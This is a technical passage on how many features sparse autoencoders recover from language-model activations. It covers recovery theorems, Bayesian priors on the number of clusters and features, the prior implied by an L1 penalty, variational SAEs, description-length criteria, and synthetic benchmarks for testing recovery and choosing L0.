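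The proof that smaller dictionaries need 2K active units links each atomic feature to the units that a competing dictionary needs to rebuild that feature's direction. Any K atomic features can occur together, so the competing dictionary must rebuild all K from one set of active units. If it always uses fewer than 2K active units, then any K features are linked to fewer than 2K units in total. Any group of up to 2K features is also linked to at least as many units as it has members, because the features' directions are linearly independent. Peng and colleagues use these two facts to show that a group of any size is linked to at least as many units as it has members. By Hall's marriage theorem, a classical result on pairing, each feature can then be assigned a unit of its own, so the competing dictionary has at least M units.

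Some dictionaries reach the limit of 2K exactly. Suppose only one feature is active at a time, and that the third of three features points halfway between the other two. One can delete the third and describe it with the first two, which takes two active units instead of one. For almost every choice of directions, though, shrinking the dictionary costs much more. Peng and colleagues prove that an exact dictionary with M′ units, where M′ is larger than the dimension d, then needs at least

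1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

active units on some input. With d = 3,072, removing a tenth of the features raises the requirement to more than 300.

### Which features a dictionary of limited size recovers

Real SAEs are neither exact nor, presumably, large enough. Theorem 2 concerns a dictionary with m units, fewer than M, trained on a particular collection of texts. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features rarer than the m-th most common. The dictionary recovers feature i if

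p_i ≥ C × T(m)

for some constant C that doesn't depend on m or M. Recovery means that a learned direction has a cosine similarity with a_i above a chosen level, such as 0.9, and that a learned unit is active on nearly the same inputs as the feature. The dictionary must use at most K active units, and its squared error must be within a fixed factor of the lowest possible.

The argument starts with a dictionary that keeps the m most common atomic features and drops the rest. Its error is at most K × T(m), so any nearly optimal dictionary has an error of the same order. If feature i is far more common than all the dropped features together, a dictionary with an error this small must reconstruct most inputs containing feature i well. Then, for most combinations of K atomic features that include i, some set of K learned units spans almost the same subspace as those features. Intersecting these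 subspaces isolates the direction a_i, as intersecting the two planes did earlier.

The number of features the theorem covers depends on how quickly features become rare. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−α), a power law. If α is above 1, T(m) shrinks roughly in proportion to m^(1−α), and the theorem covers on the order of m^(1−1/α) features, which is √m for α = 2. If C were close to 1, a dictionary of 131,072 units would be certain to recover about 50 features for α = 1.5, about 362 (0.3% of its size) for α = 2, and about 2,600 for α = 3.

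C need not be close to 1, however. For α = 2, the number of features is about √(m/C), and C depends on K. For K = 8, the proof gives a C above 10¹⁹⁰, even with every other quantity at its most favourable, and with a C that large the theorem covers no features in any dictionary that anyone could train. A much smaller constant may well be enough, and in simulations Peng and colleagues recover far more than √m of the features. For now, Theorem 2 describes how recovery should grow with dictionary size, but we can't use it to work out how many features in an actual SAE are real.

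It still leads to predictions that researchers can test by retraining. The most common features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one, and two dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that occur often in both texts.

### Parent and child features

Theorem 2 requires that whenever one feature is active, every other feature is inactive at least a fixed share of the time. Features in a hierarchy break this rule. For example, if texts about dogs always activate both "dog" and "pet", then "pet" is never inactive when "dog" is active.

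Theorem 3 deals with families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. The recovery condition is nearly the same as before, but it uses the frequencies of families and replaces m with m/3, because each family takes up three units. If a family is common enough, the dictionary contains three units whose activities match those of the parent and the two children.

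The theorem promises nothing about directions, for a reason that follows from an identity. For any number β ≥ 0,

z_pet a_pet + z_dog a_dog = (z_pet + β z_dog) a_pet + z_dog (a_dog − β a_pet)

On the right, some of the "pet" direction has been subtracted from the "dog" direction, and a higher strength for "pet" makes up the difference. Both sides give the same vector with the same number of active units, and each unit is active on the same inputs, so no amount of such data could show which "dog" direction is true.

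This matters when researchers compare dictionaries by their directions. If "dog" and "pet" are perpendicular and β = 2, the two versions of the "dog" direction have a cosine similarity of 0.45. Under the usual threshold of 0.7, they would count as different features, although they are active on the same texts.

A negative β would do more damage. With β = −1, the child's direction becomes "dog" plus "pet", and the parent's strength falls to z_pet − z_dog. If the two strengths are equal on every text about dogs, the "pet" unit is inactive on all of them. The new dictionary is just as accurate with one active unit instead of two, so a sparsity penalty favours it. Peng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the strengths vary freely and that the child can be stronger than the parent, which would make z_pet − z_dog negative. If the strengths of parents and children in real models tend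 to rise and fall together, Theorem 3 gives little protection against losing the parent.

Having too few units has a similar effect. If a dictionary has only two units for the three features "pet", "cat" and "dog", the best choice is one unit for "pet and cat" and another for "pet and dog", so no unit is active for all pets. Peng and colleagues therefore expect some broad features to disappear as dictionaries grow, then return once there are enough units for both the broad feature and the specific ones under it.

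### Where the assumptions fail

All three theorems assume that sparse features exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one might see the strength of Theorem 1's conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis behind it. The theorems also assume that sparse features account for the model's activity exactly, whereas real SAEs always leave some error. If part of the activity isn't a sparse sum of features, these theorems don't show how large that part can be before the recovered features change.

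Choosing L0 is a second difficulty. Theorem 2 assumes that exactly K features are active on every input and that the SAE may use K units. In a language model, K is unknown and probably varies, since a long technical passage is likely to involve more features than a greeting. Setting L0 too low tends to make the SAE merge features that often occur together, even when it has plenty of units. The simulations suggest that L0 can be somewhat wrong without much harm, but no theorem establishes this.

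The richness condition in Theorem 1 can't literally be true of language. With 131,072 features and 32 active at a time, there are more than 10¹²⁸ combinations, and many are impossible. For example, a word can't start with both C and D. This may be less serious than it looks. Garfinkle and Hillar's result shows that the decomposition can still be unique when few combinations occur, at least if the sparsity is known. Theorem 2 only requires that each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others, so it allows features that never occur together.

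Features that always occur together are an obstacle to uniqueness. If their strengths also keep a fixed ratio, a single unit pointing along their weighted sum can replace both, and we can't tell from the data whether there was one feature or two. If their strengths vary independently, two units are needed, but the identity for parents and children applies both ways, so neither feature's direction is determined. Nelson and colleagues also have to assume that no two units always occur together. New data can sometimes help, since two features that always occur together in Wikipedia articles may occur separately in computer code.

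A feature that fills a multidimensional subspace is harder to accommodate. Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle, so that the vectors for different dates lie in a plane. Three directions spaced evenly around the circle can reconstruct every date exactly, with at most two active at once. So can four directions, or twelve, and rotating any of these sets loses no accuracy. No number of features or set of directions is therefore the right one. The theorems exclude this case, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the restricted isometry condition whenever K is 2 or more.

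Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes are compatible with atomic features. In a large SAE, they found that the strengths of twelve month-related units on all 366 dates were enough to reproduce a curved arrangement of the dates. Eight colour units did the same for 374 colours. However, they chose the units by exploratory inspection, and any dictionary that reconstructs the dates well should preserve their arrangement to some extent. The result shows that a few units can cover a curve, but not that the model itself divides the year into twelve parts. Nelson and colleagues describe SAEs as approximating curved surfaces with flat patches, in which case the number of units reflects how finely the SAE divides the surface.

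## How priors and settings fix the number of features or clusters

Peng and colleagues define the number of features in a layer through exact dictionaries, which nobody has for a real model. Researchers report counts from fitted methods, and every fitted method includes an assumption about how many units to expect. The assumption may be explicit, as a probability distribution called a prior, or implicit in a penalty or setting. Its influence is easiest to see with clusters, where exactly one unit is active on each input.

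### The number of clusters a Dirichlet process expects

K-means requires the user to choose the number of clusters, and it returns that many whether or not the data contain any. Dirichlet process mixtures seem to avoid this choice. A mixture model treats each data point as a draw from one of several simple distributions, such as Gaussians, called components. A Dirichlet process mixture has infinitely many components, and the number of clusters is the number of components that produced at least one observed point.

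The prior on clusters has a single parameter, α. Suppose the points arrive one at a time. After i points, the next one starts a new cluster with probability α/(i + α). Otherwise it joins an existing cluster, and a cluster twice as large is twice as likely to gain it. Adding up the chances of a new cluster gives the expected number among n points:

expected clusters = Σ α/(α + i), for i from 0 to n − 1, ≈ α ln(1 + n/α)

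| α | Chance that two given points share a cluster | Expected clusters among 10,000 points | Expected clusters among 1,000,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | about 10 | about 14 |
| 10 | 9% | about 70 | about 115 |
| 100 | 1% | about 460 | about 920 |

These numbers are prior expectations, calculated before using any data. Well-separated groups can override the prior, but where groups overlap, α has more influence on the result.

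*Advances in Bayesian random partition models* (2023) notes that the expected number of clusters also grows with the amount of data, in proportion to α log(n). This is reasonable for a survey of rainforest insects, where more collecting turns up more species, but less so for a population with a fixed number of groups.

### Why more data may not reveal the true number

Biologists have used Dirichlet process mixtures on populations of the second kind. The program STRUCTURAMA uses them to estimate how many distinct populations a set of genetic samples comes from. Its developers demonstrated it on 216 impalas from two subspecies, and other researchers have applied it to avocados, sardines and geckos. The method assumes that the estimate will settle on the true number with enough samples.

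Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, proved that more data need not lead the model to the true number of clusters. If the data come from t components of exactly the type the model assumes, and α is fixed, the probability that the model assigns to t clusters does not converge to 1 as the number of data points grows. The theorem covers Gaussian components and many other types. In simulations with four Gaussian groups, the model typically found four large clusters and a few tiny extra ones.

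Miller and Harrison trace the problem mainly to the prior on cluster sizes, rather than to the rising expected number of clusters. If there are two clusters, the prior probability of sizes a and n − a is proportional to 1/(a(n − a)), which strongly favours unequal splits. With 10,000 points, the smaller cluster has a one in ten chance of being a single point and a better than even chance of holding at most 1% of the points. Moving one point into a cluster of its own hardly changes how well the model fits, and any of the n points could be the one moved. Fitting the model therefore never gives strong grounds to reject an extra cluster.

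*A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (2013) considers data drawn from one standard Gaussian, with α set to 1. Counting only the splits that isolate a single point, it shows that two clusters end up at least 1/(2√2), or about 0.35, times as probable as one. The probability of the correct answer, one cluster, therefore can't stay above 74%. Splits that remove two points, three points and so on add further terms. Like the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, the total grows without limit, so the probability of one cluster falls to zero as the amount of data increases.

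Miller and Harrison regard this as a misuse of Dirichlet process mixtures rather than a flaw in them. The models estimate the overall distribution of the data very well, because a few extra components with tiny weights barely affect it. For the same reason, a good fit is weak evidence that the number of components is right.

### When the true number can be recovered

The most direct fix is to put a prior on the number of components, giving some probability to 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) describes a 1994 result by Nobile that such models converge to the true number under mild conditions. Setting a generous fixed maximum instead is not enough. Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022) prove in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* that several common models with more components than necessary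 also fail to converge to the true number, although a processing step after fitting can recover it.

These positive results require the researcher to know what type of distribution each component has. Alamichel and colleagues cite a proof by Cai and colleagues that, when the assumed type is wrong, the estimated number of components keeps growing as data accumulate, even if the model has a prior on that number. For example, if a single group has a skewed distribution and the model uses Gaussians, adding more Gaussians keeps improving the fit. This is a serious limitation for neural networks, because nobody knows what distribution the activation vectors in a "true" cluster would follow.

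Another repair is to keep the Dirichlet process but put a prior on α and estimate it from the data. Many researchers already did this, though Miller and Harrison conjectured that the estimated number of components could still fail to converge to the true number. In *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) proved that it does converge when the components all have the same shape and a limited width, and their centres are far enough apart that no two components overlap. With α fixed, the estimate fails on the same data. A uniform prior on α between zero and any upper limit is sufficient.

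The repair works because α can shrink. With α fixed, the prior penalty for an additional cluster stays the same however large the dataset becomes. If α is free and the number of clusters stays small, the estimate of α moves towards zero, which increases the penalty. However, a rough calculation from the formula of Ascolani and colleagues suggests that the penalty grows slowly, in proportion to ln n, which is about 9 for 10,000 points and 14 for a million. A guarantee about unlimited data is therefore of little use for a dataset of ordinary size. The theorem also leaves out Gaussian components, which extend without limit and always overlap. For those, Ascolani and colleagues prove convergence only in the artificial case where every data point has the same value.

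### Checking whether there are clusters at all

None of these methods is designed to check whether dividing the data into groups is justified. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie proposed the gap statistic to do this in 2001. It starts from W_k, the sum of squared distances between the points and the centres of their clusters when the data are divided into k clusters. W_k falls as k rises, even if there are no groups. For points spread evenly along a line, the best division into two clusters reduces W_k by 75%, and the best division into ten reduces it by 99%.

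The gap statistic compares this fall with the fall on reference data that have no clusters, usually points spread evenly through a box of about the same extent as the real data:

Gap(k) = average of log W_k over reference datasets − log W_k for the real data

A large gap means k clusters fit the real data better than they fit structureless data. The usual rule is to choose the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus a margin for random variation between the reference datasets. This can be k = 1, which indicates no separate clusters.

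Deng and colleagues' comparison with Gaussian noise follows the same logic and has the same weakness, since the result depends on the reference. Points spread evenly along a curve are much easier to divide into compact pieces than points spread evenly through the surrounding box. For curved representations, such as those of dates or colours, the gap could therefore keep growing with k.

### The Indian buffet process

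The Indian buffet process plays the same role for features as the Dirichlet process does for clusters, but one input can have several active features. In the usual metaphor, inputs are customers and features are dishes on an endless buffet. The first customer takes a Poisson-distributed number of dishes with mean α. Customer i takes each previously tried dish with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who tried it, and then adds a Poisson-distributed number of new dishes with mean α/i.

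Tung, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Methods for Nonparametric Models*, describe a model that uses this prior for sums of features:

x = Φ(z ⊙ y) + noise

The columns of Φ are the feature directions, z is a list of zeros and ones from the buffet process, y contains the strengths, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. This is the decomposition that an SAE is trained to find, but with separate variables for whether a feature is active and how strong it is.

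Knowles and Ghahramani (2011), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Sparse Factor Models with Application to Gene Expression Modeling*, give the two relevant distributions. (In their application the customers are genes instead of inputs, but the formulas are the same.) For N customers,

- the number of active features per customer is Poisson with mean α;
- the total number of features is Poisson with mean α(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N).

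With α = 20 and a million inputs, the model predicts an average of 20 active features per input and about 288 features in total. For a given number of inputs, the per-input average determines the expected total. The total has a Poisson distribution, so its standard deviation is only about 17.

For a million inputs, the expected total number of features is about 14 times the expected number active per input, whatever α is. An SAE with 16,384 units and an L0 of 50 has a ratio of 328. Under the buffet process, the expected ratio would reach that level only after about 10¹⁴² inputs. If language models have thousands of features and a few dozen active at a time, this prior is badly wrong for them. Estimating α from the data, as Knowles and Ghahramani do, wouldn't correct the mismatch, because α would still determine both quantities.

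Other versions of the Indian buffet process separate the number of features per object from the total number of features. *Economic Complexity Unfolded* (Utkovski, Pradier and colleagues, 2017) uses one to infer the hidden capabilities behind countries' exports. The standard process draws every country's number of capabilities from the same distribution, with mean α, which is implausible when some economies are far more diverse than others. The paper replaces this with a chosen distribution that varies more. Another parameter allows the total number of capabilities to grow as a power of the number of countries instead of logarithmically. The model also includes one feature that is active for every country, so that the remaining features can be sparser. The extra parameters let the model fit a wider range of data, but researchers have more assumptions to report alongside the number of features.

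### The prior behind an L1 penalty

An SAE with an L1 penalty has no stated prior, but its loss corresponds to one. Suppose the reconstruction error is Gaussian noise with variance s² in each coordinate, and the strengths independently follow a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|z|/b). The most probable strengths for a given activation vector are then those that minimise

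‖x − x̂‖² + (2s²/b) Σ |z_i|

This is the SAE loss with λ = 2s²/b. Choosing λ therefore amounts to choosing how large the strengths are likely to be compared with the noise. (SAE strengths are never negative, so the exact match is an exponential distribution, the positive half of the Laplace.)

The Laplace distribution is a strange way to express a belief in sparsity, because a value drawn from it is almost never exactly zero. Under this prior, every feature is present on every input, though often weakly. Zeros appear only because the method takes the single most probable list of feature strengths, and the sharp peak of the Laplace density at zero pulls weak strengths to exactly zero.

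A spike-and-slab prior represents the belief directly by giving each feature a probability π of being active. An inactive feature has a strength of exactly zero (the spike), and an active feature's strength is drawn from a broad distribution such as a Gaussian (the slab). Measured around zero, a Laplace prior has a kurtosis of 6, while a spike-and-slab prior with a Gaussian slab has a kurtosis of 3/π. If 50 of 16,384 features are active on an average input, π is about 0.003 and the spike-and-slab kurtosis is about 980.

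Griffin and Hoff (2018), in *Testing Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, use kurtosis to test whether a Laplace prior fits the coefficients of a regression, which relate a set of measurements to an outcome. They first estimate the coefficients without an L1 penalty, since the penalty would shape the distribution they want to examine. They then compare the kurtosis of these estimates with the kurtosis of coefficients simulated from a Laplace distribution. If it falls outside the central 95% of simulated values, they reject the Laplace prior and choose a better one from a family with densities proportional to exp(−|cβ|^q), where β is a coefficient, c sets the scale, and q = 1 gives the Laplace. Smaller values of q give heavier tails and a sharper peak.

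On four real datasets, the test rejected the Laplace prior twice and accepted it twice. In both rejections the estimated q was about 0.55, and the change of prior had a large effect on the number of non-zero coefficients:

| Dataset | Coefficients | Kurtosis | Range expected under Laplace | Non-zero with Laplace prior | Non-zero with fitted prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 64 | 10.36 | 2.31 to 7.68 | 32 | 8 |
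| Glucose | 72 | 9.38 | 2.31 to 7.05 | 14 | 3 |

For each dataset, both priors gave the same estimates of the noise and of the spread of the coefficients. The number of factors judged to matter for diabetes would be 32 or 8, depending only on the assumed shape of the distribution.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. When half the coefficients are exactly zero and the rest are Gaussian, the kurtosis is 3/0.5 = 6, the same as for a Laplace distribution. A Laplace prior, under which no coefficient is exactly zero, therefore usually passes the test on such data. The test also has little power when there are few coefficients.

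The test would need changes before anyone could apply it to an SAE. Each activation vector in Gemma-2-2B has only 2,304 numbers, and the test would have to estimate 16,384 strengths from them without assuming that the strengths are sparse. Griffin and Hoff's version for cases with more unknowns than observations adds a squared penalty, but this weakens the test. Taking the kurtosis of the SAE's own strengths would be circular, because training has already pushed most of them to zero.

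### Variational SAEs and their null model

A variational SAE has an explicit prior on each unit's strength, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For each unit, the encoder computes a mean μ_i and a spread σ_i, then draws the strength at random from the Gaussian they define. An extra term in the loss, the KL divergence, measures how far this Gaussian is from the prior. The random noise limits how much information a unit can carry. In principle this should blur fine distinctions, so that nearly identical units merge and the dictionary contains fewer, more general features. Researchers could then control the level of detail by changing the weight of the KL term instead of the dictionary size.

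Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this idea on a one-layer language model, with dictionaries of 2,048 units of which 256 were active on each token. They noticed that public implementations fix every σ_i at 1 and then don't draw random samples at all. In that case the KL term is

KL = ½ Σ μ_i²

which is just a penalty on squared strengths, called an L2 penalty. The right null model is therefore an ordinary TopK SAE with an L2 penalty. If the variational SAE does no better or worse than this, the variational theory has contributed nothing.

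At first, the two versions differed in explained variance and other measures by 37 to 183 times the typical variation between training runs. Baker and Li then matched five details of the code, one after another: the gradual introduction of the penalty, the form of the bias, the initial scale of the decoder, an adjustment to its gradients, and the distribution of its initial weights. With all five matched, explained variance differed by 0.0003, and 13 runs of each version showed no significant difference on any measure. Without the null model, a researcher could easily have attributed the effects of these details to the prior.

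The L2 penalty did spread activity across more units. In the plain TopK SAE, about 500 of the 2,048 units were each active on at least 1.25% of tokens, a tenth of the rate they would have if all units were used equally. With the penalty, nearly all units were active at least this often, although dictionary size and L0 were unchanged. Explained variance fell from 0.900 to 0.846.

This does not mean that the penalised SAE found more features, because the penalty favours duplicates. One unit with strength c has a squared strength of c². If two units with the same direction each have strength c/2, their squared strengths sum to 2(c/2)² = c²/2, half as much. As Baker and Li point out, the penalty therefore tends to spread one feature over several units, the opposite of the intended merging.

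They then let the network learn σ_i and draw random samples. Explained variance fell from 0.900 to 0.329 at the lowest KL weight they tried. Removing the KL term raised it only to 0.351, so the noise caused nearly all of the drop. A TopK SAE ranks its units by strength and keeps the strongest. In a trained one, the gap between the last unit kept and the first one dropped was typically 0.0001, while the smallest noise the code allowed was about 0.05. In one trained network, two passes over the same token shared only about 50 of their 256 active units, compared with the 32 expected by chance.

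With JumpReLU, where each unit has its own threshold, the initial noise level changed the measured sparsity (L0). The SAEs had a target of 256 active units, but the average ranged from 122 to 331 depending on the noise level.

These experiments cover one small model, one layer and one dictionary size, and they don't rule out every prior on activations. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* reports sparser results from a different hybrid of variational and sparse autoencoders. Baker and Li suggest applying the noise to the decision about whether a unit is active, or using a spike-and-slab prior, which, unlike a Gaussian, gives a positive probability to values of exactly zero.

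### Dictionary size and inactive units

In most SAEs, the strongest assumption about the number of features is the dictionary size, which researchers set before training, usually to a power of two that fits their computing budget. An SAE with 16,384 units can't learn 20,000 features. Retraining with different dictionary sizes shows how the learned features change with this setting.

A dictionary can contain fewer useful units than its size suggests, because some units are never active. Researchers call these units dead and often leave them out of the count. The resulting number depends on the definition of dead as well as on the data. In the plain TopK SAE of Baker and Li, 99.3% of the units were active at least once in a million tokens, which gives 2,034 live units. If a live unit has to be active on at least 1.25% of tokens, there are about 500. The count also depends on the sample size,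 since a unit that responds to one token in ten million will probably look dead in a sample of one million.

The TopK SAEs in this study also used an auxiliary loss to revive dead units. Once a unit had been inactive for 1,000 tokens, training pushed it to explain part of what the other units had failed to reconstruct. This kind of loss moves the number of live units towards the dictionary size. It can also affect units that are rare rather than dead, because a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of being absent from any given 1,000 tokens. In a separate experiment on the model Pythia-70M, Baker and Li trained a variational SAE without the auxiliary loss, and only 1,474 of its 8,192 units remained live. That count reflects the penalty and the missing auxiliary loss as well as the data, so it doesn't measure the number of features in the layer.

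Another approach is to start with too many units and penalise the dictionary itself. Qu and Wang (2018), in *Simultaneous Sparse Dictionary Learning and Pruning*, use a penalty that shrinks unhelpful directions to zero, and the algorithm then deletes them. They generated signals of 100 numbers, each combining three of ten true directions, and began with dictionaries of 10, 15, 20 or 50 units. The final dictionaries all had close to ten units.

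This shows that a method can recover the right size when there is one, but the test was much easier than the problem in a language model. Ten directions fit into 100 dimensions without superposition. The true directions were also simple images with many zero entries, which the penalty favours. There is no reason to expect feature directions in a language model to have many zeros. The method can't add units if it starts with too few, and the weight of the penalty is one more setting to choose.

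### Choosing the size by description length

Under the principle of minimum description length, a dictionary is a code for compressing the data, and the best dictionary is the one that allows the shortest complete message at a given accuracy. In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey apply this principle to SAEs. They argue that rewarding only accuracy and a low L0 leads to ever larger dictionaries with ever more specific units. Description length counteracts this because identifying one unit among M takes about log₂ M bits, so each active unit adds more bits to the message when the dictionary is larger. In their experiment with handwritten digits, features for line segments gave shorter descriptions than features for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

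The rule improves on an arbitrary choice of size by calculating it, but the result can depend on the code used. In the coloured-shapes example of Leask and colleagues, naming the one active unit for a blue square takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits with the nine-unit dictionary. With the six-unit dictionary, naming the two active units separately takes 2 log₂ 6 = 5.17 bits, exactly 2 bits more. But the message must also include the dictionary, and the larger one has three extra directions. If each direction has 2,304 numbers stored at 8 bits each, these take 55,296 bits. The six-unit dictionary therefore gives the shorter message for fewer than 27,648 inputs, and the nine-unit dictionary for more.

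A better code changes the answer again. Every input has exactly one of three colours and one of three shapes, so a code that exploits this needs only 2 log₂ 3 = 3.17 bits per input for the six-unit dictionary, the same as for the nine-unit one. The smaller dictionary then gives the shorter total description for any number of inputs. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which features exclude one another, so choosing a code means guessing at the structure that the SAE is supposed to discover. A stricter limit on the error can also justify extra units. A count that minimises description length is therefore meaningful only for a given code, error limit and amount of data.

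## Tests on synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. They can on synthetic data, because they choose the features. They draw random directions as the true features, generate vectors that each combine a few of them, and train an SAE on the vectors alone. Then they compare the learned directions with the true ones. Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from 2022, was an early test. A plain SAE with an L1 penalty did well on its toy dataset. Later tests with more features have had mixed results.

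### Scoring recovery

The usual score for a true feature is its highest cosine similarity to any learned direction:

recovery(a_i) = max over j of cos(a_i, w_j)

Here a_i is the true direction and w_j is the learned direction of unit j. A perfect match scores 1. Researchers report either the average score or the share of features that score above a threshold such as 0.8.

The average score has a chance level well above zero. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.1 of zero, but the best match among thousands is much closer. Among m random directions in n dimensions, the expected number with a similarity of at least t to a given vector is at most

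m × exp(−n t²/2)

Among n random directions in d dimensions, roughly n·exp(−dt²/2) have a cosine similarity above t with a given true feature. For 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, this estimate falls to 1 at t = √(2 ln 3200 / 100), or about 0.40, and the best match is typically about 0.35. An SAE may therefore have learned nothing if the average best match between its directions and the true features is 0.35. Counting the true features matched above 0.8 avoids this problem, since the formula gives only 4 × 10⁻¹¹ random directions that close to a given feature.

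The count of recovered features can be too high, because one unit that blends two true features can count as recovering both. For example, if two true features have a similarity of 0.35, a learned direction halfway between them has a similarity of 0.82 to each. Some researchers therefore match features and units one to one.

A matching direction is also not enough if the unit is active on the wrong inputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) looked for features whose closely matching unit did not respond when the feature was present. These features made up as many as 77% of the matched features in a poor SAE and 9% in a very good one.

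### Good reconstruction without recovery

Earlier synthetic tests typically used about two features per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues used 32, which is closer to the ratio in dictionaries that researchers train on language models. They generated vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active in each vector, and gave the SAEs the correct number of units (3,200) and the correct L0 (20). They tested TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, as well as Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the vectors without the rest.

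In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000.

| | Equal frequencies | Uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| Features recovered by the other three types | Almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) | 7% to 9% |
| Variance explained by the other three types | About 67% | About 71% |

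Reconstruction can succeed without recovery because the same vector can be a sum of many different sets of directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for very simple data, in which every vector is a multiple of a single direction v. Take a direction u perpendicular to v, and two units with directions

w₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

w₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

The two units reconstruct a vector av, where a is positive, when both have strength a/(2 cos θ). Their parts along u cancel, and the sum is exactly av. This works for any θ below 90°, so an SAE that is allowed two active units can reconstruct the data perfectly even if neither unit points close to v.

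A dictionary could explain 67% of the variance, as the SAEs did, without containing a single true feature, because it can combine 20 units chosen from 3,200. Suppose someone reconstructs one of Korznikov and colleagues' vectors from 3,200 random directions, repeatedly choosing the direction most similar to what is left and subtracting its contribution. A match of 0.35 removes 0.35², or about 12%, of the remaining squared length. Later matches may be worse, but even if they averaged only 0.25, 20 steps would explain about 72% of the variance. An SAE's encoder makes a single pass and can't search like this, so the calculation doesn't describe how the SAEs reached 67%.

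When frequencies are uneven, a few common features also account for most of the variance. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE could miss the rarest half with hardly any effect on its reconstruction. The SAEs recovered mainly the most common features, as Peng and colleagues' theorem on dictionaries of limited size would suggest. Matryoshka SAEs recovered slightly more mid-frequency features but missed some of the most common ones.

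### Errors from a wrong L0

Researchers working on a real model don't know the correct L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used synthetic data to test what happens when an SAE's L0 is wrong. One experiment had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature tended to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. Another SAE started at the correct solution, but when it was trained with an L0 of 1.8, its units for the other four features each gained a component of the first. When the correlations were negative instead, this component was negative.

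An example shows why this lowers the error. Suppose all strengths are 1 and the SAE can have only one active unit, which it uses for feature B. The decoder's constant term supplies the average amount of feature A, which is 0.4. If A is present on 70% of the inputs that contain B, the average squared error along A's direction is 0.30. Adding 0.3 times A's direction to B's unit reduces this to 0.21. If A is present on only 10% of those inputs, subtracting 0.3 times its direction reduces the error from 0.18 to 0.09.

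When an SAE's L0 is too low, the correct dictionary can reconstruct the data worse than one that mixes features. On data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared a trained SAE with one built from the true features, both with an L0 of 5. The mean squared error was 2.73 for the trained SAE and 4.88 for the correct one. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training will move away from it. Papers often compare types of SAE by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse than the mixed one.

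An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but less than one that is too low. With an L0 of 18, many units were still correct, whereas with an L0 of 5, every unit was affected. The damage from a low L0 is hard to undo. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training gave an SAE with the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many features wrong.

To find a better L0 without knowing the true features, they propose training SAEs at several values and comparing

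c_dec = average of |cos(w_i, w_j)| over all pairs of units

c_dec rises when units pick up components of the same features, because the units then point in more similar directions. On the data with 50 features, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 units on Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. In the layers they tested first, c_dec rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 were also the best at predicting labelled concepts from a few units. Public SAEs commonly have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most are too sparse.

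They recommend using c_dec to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low, not to find an exact one. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, c_dec was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. In another layer, an L0 of 750 seemed to make some units cleaner and others more mixed than an L0 of 200, so there may be no single value that suits all units. The measure also favours perpendicular directions, and the true features in the main toy experiments were perpendicular. If related concepts in a language model have similar directions, the lowest c_dec may not occur at the true L0. An L0 of 200 is a useful guide for training, but it doesn't measure how many features are active on a token.

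With JumpReLU SAEs, L0 stayed near the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalties. L0 is better evidence about the data when it barely changes with the penalty.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) describes SAEs that were not sparse enough. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with eight or fewer active on average. In most versions of the data, some features occurred only when a parent feature did. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty. All of them reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features. The median feature's best match score averaged between 0.47 and 0.73 depending on the settings, while the chance level for dictionaries of these sizes is about 0.35. Training for twice as long made almost no difference in the one setting where Plascencia tried it.

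Plascencia concludes that trained SAEs may not find the solutions with the lowest loss, but the penalties were probably too weak to test this for sparse solutions. The SAEs averaged 75 to 123 active units per input, counting even tiny activations, while 64 can be enough to reconstruct these vectors exactly without any sparse structure. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about SAEs with an L0 near eight.

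### Benchmarks with more realistic features

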